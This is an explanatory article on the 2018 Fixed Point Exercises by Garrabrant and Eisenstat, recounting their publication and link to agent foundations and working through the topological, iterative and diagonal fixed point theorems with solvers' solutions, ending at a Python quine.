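# The Fixed Point Exercises by Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat (2018)

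## What the exercises are and why they were written

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. The function f(x) = x/2 + 1 sends 2 to 2 and changes every other number, so 2 is its only fixed point. The inputs need not be numbers. A function that reverses words turns "stop" into "pots" but leaves "level" unchanged, and its fixed points are the palindromes. Some functions have no fixed point, such as f(x) = x + 1, which changes every number. A fixed point theorem gives conditions under which a function must have at least one.

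In November 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat published three sets of exercises that lead a solver to prove the best known of these theorems. Both men did research linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The exercises appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its companion for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. They are part of a sequence called *Fixed Points*, which also contains an introduction, a discussion and four research posts.

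### Functions, surjections, continuity and function spaces

A function f from a set S to a set T assigns to each element of S exactly one element of T. Two inputs may share an output, and some elements of T may never occur as outputs. If every element of T occurs as an output, f is a surjection. Squaring is a surjection from the real numbers to the non-negative real numbers, but not from the real numbers to the real numbers, because no real number has −1 as its square.

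A function f is continuous if small changes in input produce only small changes in output. More exactly, for every input x and every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of x have outputs within ε of f(x). Continuous functions therefore have no jumps, and a function with a jump may have no fixed point. For example, let g send every number in [0,1] below 1/2 to 1, and every other number in [0,1] to 0. A fixed point of g would have to be 0 or 1, since those are its only outputs, but g swaps them. In an early exercise, the reader proves that every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point.

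The last term is the function space T^S, the set of all functions from S to T. If S = {1, 2} and T = {heads, tails}, there are two choices for the value at 1 and two for the value at 2, so T^S has 2² = 4 elements, which is why it is written with an exponent. S has only two elements, so there is no surjection from S to T^S. Counting is enough to show this for finite sets. The second set of exercises covers the same mismatch between S and T^S when S may be infinite and when the space includes only computable or only continuous functions.

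### Garrabrant's reasons

The exercises prepare readers for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that reason about themselves, other agents and the world they are part of. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares illustrates the field's central difficulty with a toy program that describes a whole universe and contains the agent as a subroutine. The task is to find the agent's best action. The obvious method is to ask what would happen if the agent took each action, but the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic program and will output exactly one, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Soares also describes toy models in which two agents each decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about the other.

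In both cases the reasoner is part of what it reasons about, which is why fixed points arise. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors react to the forecast, changing the true probability of failure to f(p). The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, so an accurate forecast exists only if f has a fixed point.

Garrabrant opens the sequence by saying that people ask him what mathematics they should study to get into agent foundations. His first answer is that the introductory class in every subfield has helped him, and that later classes have helped much less. His second is to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". He considers the two nearly the same advice, because fixed point theorems occur all over mathematics, and understanding them all requires something like the first course in each subject. He also says the theorems are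 central to how he personally thinks about agent foundations.

Garrabrant writes that the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety", though he thinks they are quite useful as preparation. His case for them rests on the breadth of the theorems, which is easy to check, and on his own experience of what helped. He offers no comparison with people who prepared in some other way.

The mathematics goes little deeper than a first course in logic, set theory, topology or computability theory, and solvers may take the posts in any order. Garrabrant suggests several ways to use the exercises. A local MIRIx group (an independent group that meets to work on MIRI's research topics) could work through them together, so that it has mathematics to do as well as papers to read. People working alone could post questions when stuck, or post solutions so that others can see another approach or catch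 mistakes. Someone short of time could skip to the discussion, look up the theorems on Wikipedia and then read MIRI's papers. The exercises could also give people a goal when learning introductory mathematics across many subfields. Readers could also show off by finding errors in the questions, which Garrabrant would probably fix and thank them for.

### The publication record

The posts came out within eight days. The dates and comment counts below come from LessWrong's index page, *Fixed Point Theorems*, and the signatures come from the AI Alignment Forum's page of the same name.

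| Post | Date in 2018 (UTC) | Signed by | Exercises | Comments on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 17 November | Garrabrant | none | 8 |
| Topological set | 17 November | Garrabrant and Eisenstat | 13 | 51 |
| Diagonalization set | 18 November | Garrabrant and Eisenstat | 13 | 25 |
| Iteration set | 22 November | Garrabrant and Eisenstat | 10 | 12 |
| Discussion | 24 November | Garrabrant | none | 2 |

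The diagonalization set went up at 00:31 UTC on the 18th, which was the afternoon of the 17th in California. The three sets contain 36 exercises, a few more than the "~30" listed on the sequence page. Garrabrant scheduled the four research posts for Wednesday 28 November. He republished them from the Agent Foundations forum, a separate site that had closed by then, as examples of research that uses fixed point theorems.

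In the introduction, Garrabrant thanks Eisenstat for helping develop the exercises, Ben Pace for editing the sequence, and "many AISFP participants" for testing the problems and noticing errors. AISFP was the AI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. According to the call for applicants, *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, it was a free 18-day course in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 27 June to 14 July 2018, for 20 to 24 participants. The organisers promised crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows) and decision theory, along with training in general reasoning and forecasting. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, confirms that the programme ran on those dates and reports that its researcher Daniel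 Filan attended and discussed alignment problems with MIRI researchers and newcomers. Garrabrant does not say which year his testers attended, but it was probably 2018, since that session ended four months before the exercises appeared.

### Three families of theorems

In the discussion post Garrabrant sorts fixed point theorems into three families, one for each set of exercises.

- Topological theorems, with Brouwer's theorem at their centre, show that a continuous function from a suitable shape to itself must have a fixed point, without showing how to find it.
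- Diagonal theorems, with Lawvere's at their centre, construct a fixed point by feeding a function a code for that same function.
- Iterative theorems, with Banach's at their centre, reach a fixed point by applying the function over and over.

The function x/2 + 1 from the start of this section illustrates the iterative method. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Garrabrant regards this third family as the least unified and splits it into theorems around Banach's, about functions that shrink distances, and theorems around Tarski's, about functions that preserve an ordering. *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises* has the same split, between exercises 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, and a solver can do either set first. Garrabrant also mentions a fourth cluster of theorems, in number theory, but leaves it out because it does not seem relevant to AI.

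To make the claim about breadth precise, he divides pure mathematics into five subfields and describes the map from the exercises' key theorems to these subfields as a surjection, meaning that the theorems cover all five. Lawvere's theorem belongs to algebra, Banach's to analysis, Brouwer's to topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to logic, and Sperner's lemma to combinatorics.

The count of five subfields is a little generous because it includes the tools and consequences of fixed point theorems along with the theorems. Sperner's lemma, a statement about coloured triangles, enters the exercises as a step towards Brouwer's theorem. Gödel's first theorem, that any consistent and sufficiently strong system of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, uses a fixed point in its proof but does not assert that one exists. The theorem that solvers meet by name in *Diagonalization Fixed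 Point Exercises* is instead Gödel's second, that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The generous count hardly matters for a study plan, since a student who works through the sets has to learn the tools anyway.

### Solutions in the comments

Garrabrant and Eisenstat published no worked solutions, though some exercises come with hints and the discussion post explains the ideas behind the theorems. Readers posted their own solutions in the comment threads under each set. The authors asked everyone to put mathematical content behind spoiler tags, which hide a passage until the reader hovers over it, and warned that moderators would enforce this strictly. The feature was new and did not always work. Several of the eight comments under the introduction concern the tags' syntax, and one solver apologised for being unable to hide long formulas.

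Most exercises have several solutions in the threads, often by quite different methods. For the two-dimensional version of Sperner's lemma, one reader recoloured vertices and tracked parity, a second counted the edges of triangles, and a third used Green's theorem from vector calculus, while admitting that the calculus was unnecessary. One exercise asks for a program that prints its own source code, and readers posted versions in Python, Haskell and Java. The harder problems are less well covered. For example, one solver who wrote out nearly everything else in the iteration set marked exercises 4, 5 and 9 as still to do.

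Readers also checked one another's work. When someone posted a proof of Banach's theorem, another reader objected that it took the continuity of the function for granted. The gap was small, since a function that shrinks all distances is continuous almost by definition. Garrabrant had also invited readers to find mistakes in the questions. One reader noticed that exercise 6 of the iteration set imposed a condition that already followed from another assumption, and one of the authors thanked the reader and dropped the assumption. This checking depended on who happened to be reading, though, so a posted solution that drew no objection may still be wrong.

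At least one solver published a write-up outside the threads, on a personal website. It covers the first eight exercises of the topological set in order, then continues to Sperner's lemma in higher dimensions. The solver acknowledges gaps, noting at exercise 5, for example, that continuity should finish the argument but that showing this needs more work.

### Reception and later study advice

The topological set drew 51 comments, the diagonalization set 25 and the iteration set 12. People may have given up after the earlier sets, or the first set may just have attracted the most curiosity and left more to resolve. The totals include questions, replies and complaints about the tags, so they do not show how many people solved the exercises.

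One of the most thorough solvers of the topological set thanked the authors and called the posts "really quite helpful". The solver had heard of the proof of Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma without realising how nice it was, and now preferred it to the usual topological proof, but was still "kinda skeptical about usefulness towards alignment". Another reader, stuck on Sperner's lemma in higher dimensions, asked for a hint because learning enough geometry would lead "pretty far afield from maths useful for ai-risk". Neither remark refutes Garrabrant, who had conceded at the outset that the exercises had no direct connection to alignment. But the remarks do suggest that his indirect argument, that the exercises are good preparation, did not persuade everyone who did them.

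MIRI soon recommended the exercises to anyone who wanted a particular problem set. It did so in a March 2019 note at the top of Soares's guide, where it also quoted Garrabrant's two answers in full. That note is still there, below a second one from June 2022. In the newer note, MIRI says it has only lightly updated the guide since 2015 and directs newcomers to other material first, including its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which it wrote with MIRIx groups in mind.

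Garrabrant's advice starts from general mathematics, but more recent study advice tends to start elsewhere. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, for people who want to join one mathematical programme in alignment, has two entries under agent foundations: a paper on decision theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski. Both come after technical papers on reinforcement learning, so the list, like Garrabrant's advice, puts mathematical material ahead of the theory of agents. The list is kept "more or less up-to-date" and is used with scholars in MATS, a research training programme. An undated guide, Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and covers where these models break down in realistic settings.

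Agent foundations is an active field. *Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) announces a five-day conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series. Iliad, the organisation behind it, also offers newcomers a month-long course in London, run three times in 2026, in April, June and August. According to *Announcement Iliad Intensive Iliad Fellowship*, the course covers agent foundations, learning theory, interpretability and other topics, and Iliad selects applicants for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Many of those applicants will have met Brouwer's and Banach's theorems as undergraduates.

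## The topological and iteration exercises

### Sperner's lemma

Exercise 1, the first in the topological set, is to prove Sperner's lemma in one dimension. Each vertex of a path with n edges is blue or green, with the leftmost vertex blue and the rightmost green. The reader must show that an odd number of edges join a blue vertex to a green one. The colour changes exactly at these edges, and it must change an odd number of times because the path starts on blue and ends on green.

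Exercise 2 uses the lemma to prove the intermediate value theorem, which says that if f is continuous on [0,1], with f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0, then f(x) = 0 for some x. If f(0) = 0, then x = 0 works. Otherwise, we cut [0,1] into n equal pieces and colour each division point blue if f is negative there and green if not. By the lemma, some piece has a blue end and a green end. We choose one such piece for every n. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence, so some subsequence of the blue ends converges to a point x. The matching green ends also converge to x, because the length of the pieces tends to 0. By continuity, f(x) is a limit of negative numbers and also a limit of non-negative numbers, so f(x) = 0.

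For exercise 3, let f be a continuous function from [0,1] to itself. Then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it is 0 somewhere on the interval, and f has a fixed point there. This can fail without the endpoints. On the open interval (0,1), the function x/2 has no fixed point, because its only fixed point is 0.

The two-dimensional lemma concerns a large triangle built from n² small ones. Each vertex is red, blue or green, with no red on the bottom side, no green on the left side and no blue on the right side. The top corner must therefore be red, the bottom left corner blue and the bottom right corner green. Exercise 4 is to show that an odd number of small triangles have vertices of all three colours.

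The proof counts the blue-green edges of each small triangle and adds up the counts. An edge inside the large triangle belongs to two small triangles, so it adds 2 to the total, while an edge on the boundary adds 1. The left side has no green vertices and the right side has no blue ones, so blue-green edges on the boundary occur only along the bottom. The bottom side runs from a blue corner to a green one, so by the one-dimensional lemma it contains an odd number of these edges. The total is therefore odd. A small triangle with all three colours contributes one blue-green edge to the total. A triangle with both blue and green vertices but no third colour contributes two, and every other triangle contributes none. The number of three-coloured triangles must therefore be odd.

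In *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Shapiro (2015) gives this count and then turns it into a search. The small triangles are rooms, and the blue-green edges are doors. A walker enters from outside through a door in the bottom side and never uses a door twice. A room has at most two doors, so the walk never branches. It ends either in a room with one door, which is a three-coloured triangle, or back outside through another door in the bottom side. Each walk that ends outside uses two of the bottom doors, and the number of bottom doors is odd, so some walk must end in a three-coloured room.

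One reader asked why exercise 2 needs the lemma, since one can repeatedly halve the interval and keep a half whose ends differ in colour. This works on a line, but another solver explained why it fails in a triangle. If one subdivides a small three-coloured triangle further, the new vertices on its sides need not obey the colour rules, so the lemma no longer applies inside it.

### Brouwer's theorem

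Each point of a triangle has three non-negative coordinates, one for each corner, that add up to 1. The top corner is (1,0,0), and the bottom side consists of the points whose first coordinate is 0. Let f be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. If f moves a point p, at least one coordinate of f(p) is smaller than the same coordinate of p, because both sets add up to 1. Following Shapiro, we colour p by a coordinate that falls: red for the top corner's coordinate, blue for the bottom left's, green for the bottom right's. On the bottom side the top corner's coordinate is already 0 and cannot fall, so no point there is red. The rules for the other two sides hold for the same reason.

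The next step is to subdivide the triangle more and more finely. If f fixes a vertex of some subdivision, the proof is done. If not, Sperner's lemma gives a three-coloured small triangle in every subdivision. As on the line, a subsequence of these triangles shrinks to a single point x. For each coordinate, every triangle in the subsequence has a corner where f lowers that coordinate, so by continuity no coordinate of f(x) is larger than the same coordinate of x. The coordinates of both points add up to 1, so f(x) = x.

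Exercises 5 and 6 split this argument into two steps. Exercise 5 replaces the second triangle with a disk divided into three coloured sectors. A continuous map from the triangle to the disk that obeys the same rules on the sides must send some point to the centre, the only place where all three colours meet. A solver can apply this result to the displacement f(p) − p for exercise 6.

The fixed point result for triangles extends to other compact convex sets in the plane by projection. Let S be such a set, f a continuous function from S to itself, and T a triangle that contains S. Let π send each point of T to the nearest point of S. This point is unique, because the midpoint of two nearest points would lie in S and be nearer still. The exercise lets solvers assume that π is continuous. The composition f∘π is then a continuous function from T to itself, so it has a fixed point x. Since f takes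 values in S, x lies in S, so π(x) = x and therefore f(x) = x.

Exercises 9 and 10 extend this argument to n dimensions, with n + 1 colours and a simplex (a tetrahedron when n = 3) in place of the triangle. The proof now counts faces that carry the first n colours, and the lemma one dimension down shows that an odd number of them lie on the boundary. One reader worried that cutting the corners off a tetrahedron leaves an octahedron, then found that the octahedron divides into four irregular tetrahedra, which is enough for the proof. Another solver skipped the colours in exercise 10 and used homology, which assigns algebraic objects called groups to shapes. That proof is shorter for readers who already know algebraic topology.

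### Kakutani's theorem

Section 1 gave a function with a jump at 1/2 and no fixed point. Kakutani's theorem deals with such jumps by letting an input have a set of outputs. A fixed point is then an x that belongs to its own set, x ∈ f(x). Allowing several outputs is useful in game theory, where a player may have several equally good replies to an opponent. The theorem guarantees a fixed point when f maps a compact convex set to its subsets, every f(x) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of f is closed. The graph is the set of pairs (x, y) with y in f(x), and it is closed if it contains all its limit points.

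The example in exercise 12 sends every x below 1/2 to {0}, every x above 1/2 to {1}, and 1/2 to the whole interval [0,1]. The graph is a step with its vertical part drawn in, and the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Reversing the step, so that inputs below 1/2 go to {1} and those above go to {0}, leaves 1/2 as the only fixed point. That fixed point depends on convexity. If 1/2 went to the two-element set {0, 1} instead, the graph would still be closed but there would be no fixed point.

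Garrabrant and Eisenstat approach the theorem by approximating f with ordinary continuous functions. For the step, let fₙ be 0 up to 1/2 − 1/n, rise linearly to 1 at 1/2 + 1/n, and stay there. Every point of either graph lies within 1/n of the other graph, so the Hausdorff distance between the graphs, which is the greatest distance from a point on either graph to the other graph, tends to 0. Exercise 11 uses such approximations to show that f has a fixed point. Each fₙ has a fixed point xₙ by Brouwer's theorem, so (xₙ, xₙ) lies on its graph. A subsequence of these pairs converges to some (x, x), which must lie on the closed graph of f, so x ∈ f(x).

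In exercise 12, which gave solvers the most trouble, the task is to find approximations of this kind for every function that meets Kakutani's conditions. One solver handled functions with finitely many vertical parts but did not finish the general case. The statement also fails when the domain is a single point and f sends it to all of [0,1], because the graph of a continuous function then has only one point and cannot come close to a whole segment. This exception does not affect Kakutani's theorem, which is obvious for a single point.

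Another solver avoided the difficulty by proving exercise 13 directly. The solver subdivides a simplex finely, chooses one element of f(v) for each vertex v, and interpolates linearly between the chosen values. By Brouwer's theorem, the resulting continuous function has a fixed point, which is a weighted average of the values chosen at the corners of one small simplex. As the subdivisions get finer, there is a subsequence in which the fixed points converge to some x and the weights and chosen values also converge. The limits of the values belong to f(x) because the graph of f is closed. Since f(x) is convex, it also contains their weighted average, which is x. This proof is easier because the approximations only have to stay near the graph, whereas exercise 12 also requires them to come near every point of the graph.

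### No continuous choice of fixed point

In exercise 8 the authors ask solvers to reflect on how little these proofs reveal about where the fixed point is. The task is to find functions fₜ from [0,1] to itself that vary continuously with t, but whose fixed points no one can choose so that they vary continuously too. One solver's answer slides a ramp downwards:

fₜ(x) = min(max(x − t + 1/2, 0), 1), for t from 0 to 1.

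When t < 1/2, fₜ moves every point to the right, stopping at the end of the interval, so the only fixed point is 1. When t > 1/2, it moves every point to the left, and the only fixed point is 0. At t = 1/2, every point is fixed. The outputs of two functions in the family never differ by more than their values of t do, so the family is continuous. But any choice of one fixed point for each t jumps from 1 to 0 as t passes 1/2.

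The failure does not depend on there being a moment when every point is fixed. Another solver used the S-shaped curve fₜ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(10(t − x))), which never has more than three fixed points. For small t, the only fixed point is near 1. A continuous choice can follow this fixed point until t reaches about 0.68, where the point vanishes and the only remaining fixed point is close to 0.

Szymik (2013), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, shows that among non-empty convex subsets of Banach spaces (complete vector spaces with a notion of length, such as ordinary n-dimensional space), only single points always allow a continuous choice of fixed point. A convex set with two points contains the segment between them, and some continuous map r sends the whole set onto that segment and leaves each point of the segment in place. If fₜ is a bad family on the segment, the functions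 fₜ(r(x)) have the same fixed points, so they form a bad family on the whole set. Exercise 8 therefore has a solution on every set that the Brouwer exercises cover, except a single point.

Searching by computer does not remove the difficulty, because Shapiro's walk through the rooms finds a point that f moves very little, and such a point need not be near a fixed point. In the ramp family with t = 0.499, the function moves 0 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. A reader of the discussion post mentioned the stronger fact that some computable continuous function from the unit square to itself has no computable fixed point.

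### Banach's theorem

*Iteration Fixed Point Exercises* begins with contractions, which satisfy a much stronger condition than continuity. A function f on a metric space (a set with a distance d) is a contraction if there is a constant q < 1 such that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ q·d(x, y) for all x and y. A metric space is complete if every Cauchy sequence (one whose terms eventually lie as close together as one likes) has a limit. By Banach's theorem, a contraction on a non-empty complete metric space has exactly one fixed point.

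Start anywhere, at x₀, and let xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ). Each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so d(xₙ, xₙ₊₁) ≤ qⁿ·d(x₀, x₁). The distance from xₙ to any later term is at most the sum of the steps between them, and the geometric series gives

d(xₙ, xₘ) ≤ (qⁿ + qⁿ⁺¹ + …)·d(x₀, x₁) = d(x₀, x₁)·qⁿ/(1 − q) for every m > n.

The right-hand side tends to 0, so the sequence is Cauchy and has a limit x\*. Letting m grow gives the same bound for d(xₙ, x\*). Since f is continuous, f(x\*) is the limit of f(xₙ) = xₙ₊₁, so f(x\*) = x\*. If y were another fixed point, then d(x\*, y) = d(f(x\*), f(y)) ≤ q·d(x\*, y), so the distance must be 0.

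When iterating x/2 + 1 from 0, the first step has length 1 and q = 1/2, so the error bound after n steps is 2/2ⁿ. This equals the true error, since the sequence starts at distance 2 from the fixed point and every step halves the distance.

Exercise 3 shows why q has to be fixed in advance. Let f(x) = x + 1/x on [1, ∞). The distance between f(x) and f(y) is |x − y|·(1 − 1/(xy)), which is less than |x − y| when x and y differ. But the factor approaches 1 as x and y grow, so no single q works. The function has no fixed point, since 1/x is never 0. Iterating from 1 gives 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, and the sequence goes to infinity even though its steps keep shrinking.

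Two other posted answers to exercise 3 are wrong, though neither drew an objection. One sends a pair (x, n) to (x + 1/n, n + 1), which leaves the distance between pairs with the same n unchanged. The other shifts infinite sequences of 0s and 1s one place to the right, which fixes the sequence 000…. No other function on this space of sequences could answer the exercise either, because the space is compact. On a non-empty compact space, some point x minimizes d(x, f(x)), and if that minimum were positive, applying f again would give a smaller distance.

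### Gradient descent and Markov chains

Exercise 4 applies Banach's theorem to gradient descent, which minimises a function F by repeatedly moving x in the steepest downhill direction, replacing it with x − ε∇F(x), where ε is the step size. A fixed point of this rule is a point where the gradient is 0. The exercise assumes that F is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and that its second derivative is bounded, so it never curves too sharply.

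The function F(x, y) = (x² + 10y²)/2 has gradient (x, 10y), so a gradient descent step of size ε multiplies x by 1 − ε and y by 1 − 10ε. With ε = 2/11 the factors are 9/11 and −9/11, so the rule is a contraction with q = 9/11, the smallest q any step size gives for this function. After 35 steps, any starting point is a thousand times closer to the minimum. With ε = 1/4 the second factor is −1.5, and y grows without limit.

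The lower bound on curvature makes the step shrink distances in every direction, and the upper bound determines how small ε must be. The lecture notes *Lecture Fixed point methods* use both bounds. If the curvature lies between m and L, a step of 1/L gives a contraction with q = √(1 − m/L). One posted solution to exercise 4 takes ε = 1 and never uses the upper bound on the second derivative. Its conclusion fails for F(x) = 100x², where a step of size 1 sends x to −199x.

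Exercise 5 concerns a Markov chain, which moves at random among N states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The solver must show that if all these probabilities are positive, the chain settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. The function here is the transition rule, acting on probability distributions, and one solver proved that it is a contraction with q = 1 − Ne, where e is the smallest of the probabilities.

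### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

The second half of the exercises uses order instead of distance. In a partially ordered set, some pairs of elements satisfy x ≤ y and others may not be comparable. A function f is monotonic if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Exercise 6 is to show that a monotonic function on a finite partially ordered set has a fixed point if x ≤ f(x) for some x. Applying f repeatedly gives x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(f(x)) and so on. Because the set is finite, this sequence must eventually repeat a value. The sequence never decreases, so all the terms between two occurrences of that value must be equal, which makes the value a fixed point. The condition x ≤ f(x) matters because, on a set of two incomparable elements, the function that swaps them is monotonic but has no fixed point.

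Applying f repeatedly can produce an increasing sequence that doesn't reach a fixed point in finitely many steps. In a complete lattice, where every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, we can continue the sequence by taking the least upper bound of all the iterates so far as step ω and applying f from there. For example, let f be the function on [0,2] that sends x to (x + 1)/2 when x < 1 and to (x + 2)/2 when x ≥ 1. Starting from 0, the iterates 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … approach 1, which is step ω. But f(1) = 3/2, so the sequence keeps increasing and reaches the fixed point 2 only after a second infinite run of steps. In exercise 7 the solver shows that such a sequence always reaches a fixed point, because otherwise it would pass through more distinct elements than the lattice contains.

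Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, prove that iterating f from x ends at the least fixed point above x. If u is a fixed point and x ≤ u, then f(x) ≤ f(u) = u, and every later step also stays at or below u. Exercise 8, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, follows. Given any set of fixed points, let s be its least upper bound in the lattice. Each y in the set satisfies y = f(y) ≤ f(s), so s ≤ f(s), and iterating from s ends at the least fixed point above them all. Reversing the order gives greatest lower bounds, so the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice.

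Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proves that a fixed point exists without using iteration. Let u be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). Every such x satisfies x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so u ≤ f(u). Then f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of those x, which gives f(u) ≤ u and therefore f(u) = u. The proof is short, but using it to find u would require already knowing every x with x ≤ f(x).

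If f also preserves least upper bounds of increasing chains, iterating it from the least element reaches the least fixed point by step ω. This is Kleene's fixed point theorem. The function on [0,2] fails this condition at 1. Garrabrant describes the theorem in the discussion post but did not set it as an exercise. It differs from Kleene's recursion theorem, which belongs with the diagonal arguments.

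### The Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem

The last two exercises use the lattice of subsets of a set, ordered by inclusion. An injection is a function that never sends two inputs to the same output. Given injections f from A to B and g from B to A, the theorem provides a bijection, a function that pairs off the elements of A and B with none left over. Uhl, in *Tarski's Fixed Point Theorem*, derives it from the map

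X ↦ A − g(B − f(X))

on subsets of A. If X grows, then f(X) grows, B − f(X) shrinks, its image under g shrinks, and what remains of A grows. The map is therefore monotonic and has a fixed point C, for which A − C = g(B − f(C)). Now pair each element of C with its image under f, and each element outside C with the element of B that g sends to it. The first rule uses up f(C) and the second uses up everything else in B.

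Let A and B both be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with f(n) = g(n) = n + 1. Neither function is a bijection, since both miss 0. Start from the empty set. Its image under f is empty, g sends all of B to {1, 2, 3, …}, and removing that from A leaves {0}. Repeating the map gives {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, and at step ω the set of all even numbers, which is a fixed point. The bijection applies f to even numbers, sending 2k to 2k + 1, and the inverse of g to odd numbers, sending 2k + 1 to 2k, so it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on.

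One run is enough for any sets, because this map meets Kleene's condition. One solver wrote the answer down directly as the elements of A outside the image of g, together with everything reached from them by repeatedly applying f and then g.

### Existence and convergence

A quarter turn of a disk about its centre shows the difference between the two sets of exercises. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and the centre is one, but iterating from any other point repeats the same four points forever. If f preserves order, iteration can climb to a fixed point if it starts where x ≤ f(x), or descend to one if it starts where x ≥ f(x). Different starting points may lead to different fixed points.

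Iterating a contraction converges to the same point from every start. With n = 0, Banach's bound is d(x₀, x\*) ≤ d(x₀, f(x₀))/(1 − q), so a point that f barely moves is close to the fixed point, unlike 0 in the ramp family. The jump in exercise 8 also cannot happen, because if two contractions share the same q and never differ by more than δ, their fixed points lie within δ/(1 − q) of each other.

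## The diagonalization exercises and Lawvere's theorem

### From Cantor's table to a fixed point

*Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* begins with Cantor's argument that a set S is smaller than the set of its subsets. The argument doesn't rely on counting, so it also works for infinite sets. Let S = {1, 2, 3}, and let g assign each element a row of zeros and ones.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
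| g(1) | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| g(2) | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| g(3) | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 1, and flipping each entry gives the row 1, 0, 0. This row differs from g(1) in the first place, from g(2) in the second and from g(3) in the third, so it is missing from the table. Each row also describes a subset of S, with a 1 for each element in the subset. The missing row describes the set of all s that are not in g(s). The same definition gives a missing subset for any S, so no function from S to its set of subsets is a surjection, which proves Exercise 1.

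In exercise 2, any set T that has a function f without fixed points replaces {0, 1}, and f does the flipping. Given g from S to T^S, let h(s) = f(g(s)(s)). If g reached h, there would be a y with g(y) = h, and evaluating both sides at y would give

g(y)(y) = h(y) = f(g(y)(y)).

But then f would have the fixed point g(y)(y), so g cannot reach h.

Exercise 3 reverses the argument, starting with a surjection g and any function f from T to itself. Since g is surjective, there is some y with g(y) = h, and the same algebra shows that g(y)(y) is a fixed point of f.

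One solver answered exercise 3 with "T has only one element. Use that one," which is correct for plain sets. If T had two elements a and b, the function that sends a to b and everything else to a would have no fixed point, so by exercise 2 the surjection assumed in exercise 3 could not exist.

The result becomes interesting when only some functions are allowed, because the function that swaps a and b may then be excluded. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses plain sets, but notes that in most applications the sets carry extra structure and only functions that respect it are allowed. The proof still works as long as h is allowed, which it is if one may copy s into the pair (s, s), evaluate g(s)(s′) as a function of two inputs, and apply f. Exercises 4 to 9 restrict the functions in different ways.

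### Computable functions and the halting problem

In exercise 4, S is the set of all strings, T is {true, false}, and the function space contains only the total computable functions from S to T, meaning those for which some program gives the answer on every input. A function g from S into this space is computable if a single program can compute g(x)(y) from x and y. Given such a g, the function h(x) = not g(x)(x) is also total and computable, but it differs from each g(x) at input x, so it is not in the range of g.

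There are only as many programs as strings, so a surjection from strings to total computable functions exists. For example, one can send each program that answers true or false on every input to the function it computes, and every other string to the function that is always true. By exercise 4, no program computes this surjection, which a counting argument would not show.

Exercise 5 derives the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a program could compute halt(x, y), which is true exactly when program x eventually stops on input y. Let g(x) be the function that sends y to halt(x, y). Then g is computable. It is also a surjection, because for any total computable function k into {true, false}, some program computes k(y), stops if the answer is true and loops forever if it is false. If x is the code of that program, then g(x) = k. This contradicts exercise 4, so no program computes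 halt.

If programs are allowed to run forever, an interpreter gives a computable surjection onto all the functions that programs compute, including those with no answer for some inputs, because it can run any program x on any input y. Exercise 3 then implies that even "not" has a fixed point. To find it, let d be the program that takes a program x, runs it on its own code, and negates the answer. Running d on its own code starts another run of d on its own code, and so on forever. The fixed point is the lack of an answer, which negation leaves unchanged.

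### Continuous functions into the circle

Exercise 6 asks for a proof that no topological space X has a continuous surjection onto the space of continuous functions from X to the circle. The flip is a half turn of the circle, which is continuous and moves every point. For any continuous g from X to this function space, the function that sends x to the point opposite g(x)(x) is continuous but not in the image of g. One solver noted that the same proof works for a torus, a cylinder or a sphere but not for a disk, because every continuous function from the disk to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The proof fails for the same reason for the interval [0,1], which is the case in Garrabrant's research problem.

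Another reader thought they had a counterexample. They took X to be the real line and sent the pair (x, y) to the point of the circle at angle x + y. This map is continuous and reaches every point of the circle. But the exercise requires g to reach every continuous function from X to the circle. Here g(x) is the function that sends y to the point at angle x + y. Each of these functions winds round the circle at the same speed, so g misses all the constant functions. Someone replied with a smaller case of the same mistake. There is a surjection from pairs of bits to bits, but none from bits to functions from bits to bits.

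### Programs that contain their own source

Exercise 7 asks for a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A short one in Python is:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

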